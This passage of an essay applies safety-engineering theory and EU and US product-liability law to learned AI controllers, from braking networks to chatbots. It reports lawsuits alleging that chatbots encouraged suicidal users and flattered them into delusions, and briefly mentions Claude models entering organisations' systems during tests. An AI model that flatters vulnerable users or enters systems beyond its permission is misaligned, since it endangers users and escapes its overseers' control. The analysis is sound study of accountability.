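Another response is that "flawed design" doesn't apply to a learned rule, and the Handbook offers some support for this view. In Appendix F, Leveson and Thomas recommend systems theory, on which STAMP is based, for systems that people create through an engineering process, "where the basic design is known and changes are controlled". They consider complexity theory more suitable for natural systems such as the weather, and for communities, whose behaviour "cannot be designed but instead must be experienced and studied as it arises".

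That is a fair description of how developers find out what a large network does. They know its architecture, but they learn how it treats people with bicycles by watching it. Calling a rule badly designed also seems to imply that there was a design to compare it with, and nobody wrote down how this network should weigh a bicycle against a bus stop. Someone who takes this view would see the rule as something like a natural phenomenon, which can't be badly specified or badly implemented.

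Under this position, engineers should treat the network's behaviour as a hazard to be measured and contained. Appendix F describes suitable tools, though it was not written for networks. The best is an intrinsically safe design, which cannot produce the hazard. Next come passive controls, such as a speed governor or a fusible plug that melts and releases steam when a boiler overheats. These rely on basic physical principles and do not have to detect anything. Active controls, which must detect a dangerous condition and correct it, come last because more can go wrong with them.

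A governor could limit the braking car to 10 mph instead of 30 wherever pedestrians are likely. Impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so it would fall to one ninth. The limit would help whether the developers had set the wrong penalty, stopped training too early or had an unlucky sample. But the car would still hit the person, and a slow car is less useful. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that passive controls are more restrictive. Many of them also act only when a part fails or crosses a physical limit. A deadman switch, for instance, would not react to a network that is running normally but does not brake.

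The position claims more than Appendix F supports. Leveson and Thomas's condition is that the basic design of the *system* is known. Engineers know how the car's cameras, network and brakes connect, and they decide when to install a new version of the network, so the system can meet both conditions even if one component is opaque. Pilots are opaque too, and the Handbook applies STPA to them and to whole organisations. The condition is harder to meet if the network keeps learning after release, because nobody controls each change.

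Developers can change the score, the data and the network. If they abandon the category, they may also stop asking which of these produced the unsafe rule, and build more and more protection around the controller instead of improving it.

### Human controllers and unwritten rules

The remaining position is that STAMP never required a control algorithm to have an author. Leveson writes that algorithms include both the procedures engineers design and those human controllers actually use. Initial training, written procedures, feedback and experimentation over time shape the procedures people use. Leveson and Thomas likewise describe a person's control algorithm as decision-making shaped by training, procedures and past experience.

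A driver who has rolled through the same stop sign for years without meeting another car may follow a rule nobody wrote, "slow down here but don't stop". The habit developed because it saved a few seconds each time and nothing bad happened, much as a score shapes a network. An analyst using STAMP would readily call it an unsafe control algorithm because it violates the constraint that cars must give way at the junction. The analyst can see this without a specification of the driver's habits.

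By the same reasoning, the braking car's rule is flawed because it does not enforce the constraint that the car must brake for people who may enter its path. The reasoning applies to all four cases in the table, including the one where neither the score nor the training was at fault. The constraint comes from the hazard analysis, so it can exist before the network does, and developers can also use it to check a repair.

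In the Handbook's own example, the flaw is in procedures that someone wrote, which never told the pilots to switch off a faulty brake computer. But Leveson's account also covers rules that people develop on the job, and she treats their "natural adaptation" as the human counterpart of bad modifications by maintainers.

The comparison with people is a less reliable guide to repairs. A company can tell its drivers to stop at the sign even when the road looks empty, explain why, and expect most of them to do the same at similar junctions. Engineers can put such an instruction in a language model's prompt, but a braking network can't take one. Engineers have to retrain it, and they can't assume that it will generalize as a person would.

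Driving tests rely on a similar assumption. An examiner who sees a learner stop for people at crossings can reasonably expect the learner to stop for someone pushing a bicycle, because people tend to generalise in similar ways. A network can stop for people at crossings but fail to stop for someone pushing a bicycle. Its flaws also affect every car the manufacturer sells, because they all use the same weights, whereas a driver's bad habit affects only one car.

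A rule that nobody wrote can therefore be flawed, as long as there is a safety constraint to judge it against. Authorship still matters for the repair, because developers need something they can change. For most learned controllers today, that means the score, the data or the tests in the developers' own control loop, and protections around the network cover what these miss.

### Defective software under the new European rules

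Courts also have to deal with faults that nobody wrote, and they can't wait for engineers to agree on how to classify them. The most detailed legal text is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it in national law. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

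The Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

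This test depends mainly on behaviour. If the public is entitled to expect a self-driving car to brake for a person with a bicycle, a car that drives on is defective, whether its developers set the wrong penalty or had an unlucky sample. Under the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, a manufacturer whose product can learn to do things that nobody expected is still responsible for any harm this causes. The relevant design choice is then the decision to sell a product that can behave unexpectedly, which the manufacturer made even though nobody wrote the rule.

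The Directive also covers rules that become unsafe over time. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product counts as within their control as long as they can supply updates. The manufacturer whose braking car became unsafe after the bus stop moved might therefore be liable for failing to update it.

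If continued learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the product as put on the market again at that moment. For products without more specific safety rules, a modification is substantial if it changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A controller sold before December 2026 might come under the new rules this way.

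Manufacturers may have a defence if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the objective state of knowledge, not what the developers noticed. The developers who recorded a million encounters and saw no bicycles could have revealed the flaw with one staged encounter, though they might reply that nobody could have known which of countless rare situations to stage. It is uncertain how courts will treat that argument, and member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence.

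Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, even if the better one is an update. Developers can therefore retrain a network after an accident without automatically conceding that the old version was defective. A safer alternative may still be relevant evidence, since the court must consider all the circumstances.

Injured people do not have to explain how the network went wrong. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and they show that one is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. A court could therefore award compensation without learning whether the car misjudged the pedestrian or gave too little weight to avoiding her.

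Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and manufacturers are not liable for products they never placed on the market or put into service. So it would probably not help the organisations whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

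### Design defects in American courts

American law distinguishes design defects from manufacturing defects, and learned controllers don't fit neatly into either category. A leading example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerns a Florida crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Reuters reported that the driver admitted he had not been driving safely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

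The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (June 2025) allowed the design-defect claim against Tesla to go to trial. The judge dismissed the manufacturing claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. In Florida, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its risks outweighed its benefits.

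Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one alleged design defect was that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle. The crash happened on one of these, a two-lane surface street. A jury can judge this alleged defect without knowing what any network had learned, because engineers can write the rule for where a driver may switch the system on. The order also discusses expert opinions on how the car monitored its driver and on what triggered its collision warnings and emergency braking. The triggers are closer to the controller's own decisions.

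The distinction between design and manufacturing defects would matter more for the car that learned an unsafe rule by chance. Its flaw arose much like a manufacturing flaw, because the same process on another day might have produced a safe car. But the developers never specified a rule for people with bicycles, so the plaintiffs could not easily show that the car departed from its intended design. The manufacturer also copied the same weights into every car, and Florida law treats a flaw shared by an entire product line as a design defect. A design can therefore be defective in this legal sense even if nobody designed the part that failed.

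Cases about chatbots test the idea more directly. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbots. The ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions within it. The judge accepted that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but this was an early ruling on what the family could argue. Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

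For a language model, the line between the app and the expression is unclear. A missing age check is plainly part of the app. A tendency to encourage a distressed user appears only in the model's words, but it comes from the same weights in every conversation.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them, is central to the lawsuits that a San Francisco court grouped together in February 2026 as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to National Law Review, the court's order covers 12 cases, whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequately testing its "sycophantic design". Sycophancy usually emerges from training rather than from a rule a programmer wrote, so these cases could decide whether a learned tendency counts as design.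 The order does not settle that question.

Developers may answer with an argument described in another National Law Review article, that design defect law fits generative AI poorly because nobody can trace a particular output to particular code. Plaintiffs would then struggle to identify a feasible alternative design. This argument is the legal counterpart of giving up the category, and it has the same weakness, because an alternative design does not have to be different code. It could be a different training score, a filter on the model's replies or a rule that ends certain conversations. Plaintiffs could test the original model and the altered one on the same prompts, much as engineers compared rules for the braking car by their scores.

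A negligence claim instead concerns the developers' conduct. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court would not extend product liability to social media platforms, so the plaintiffs won on negligence alone. A similar claim about a learned controller would depend on whether its developers took reasonable care over the data, the score and the tests. The developers who took a fair sample and trained correctly might well win such a case, although their car would probably be defective under the EU Directive.

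| Legal test | What it mainly examines | The car that learned an unsafe rule by chance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Behaviour, against the safety the public may expect | Probably defective |
| Florida, consumer expectations | Behaviour, against what an ordinary consumer expects | Probably defective |
| Florida, risk and utility | Risks against benefits, often with a safer alternative in mind | Depends on the cost of avoiding the flaw |
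| Manufacturing defect | Departure from the intended design | Probably not defective |
| Negligence | The developers' conduct | Possibly no liability |

These tests determine who pays, and a court can apply most of them without finding out why the network behaved as it did. Leveson aims to prevent accidents and rejects the idea that they have a single root cause, so a verdict against the developers would be only the start of a STAMP analysis.

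Lawsuits can still give engineers some of the evidence they need. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume the product is defective. That evidence could include the training data, the score and the version of the network that was running. The court can also require the manufacturer to create new documents from its records. But the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so it would not help with a network the manufacturer had already deleted.
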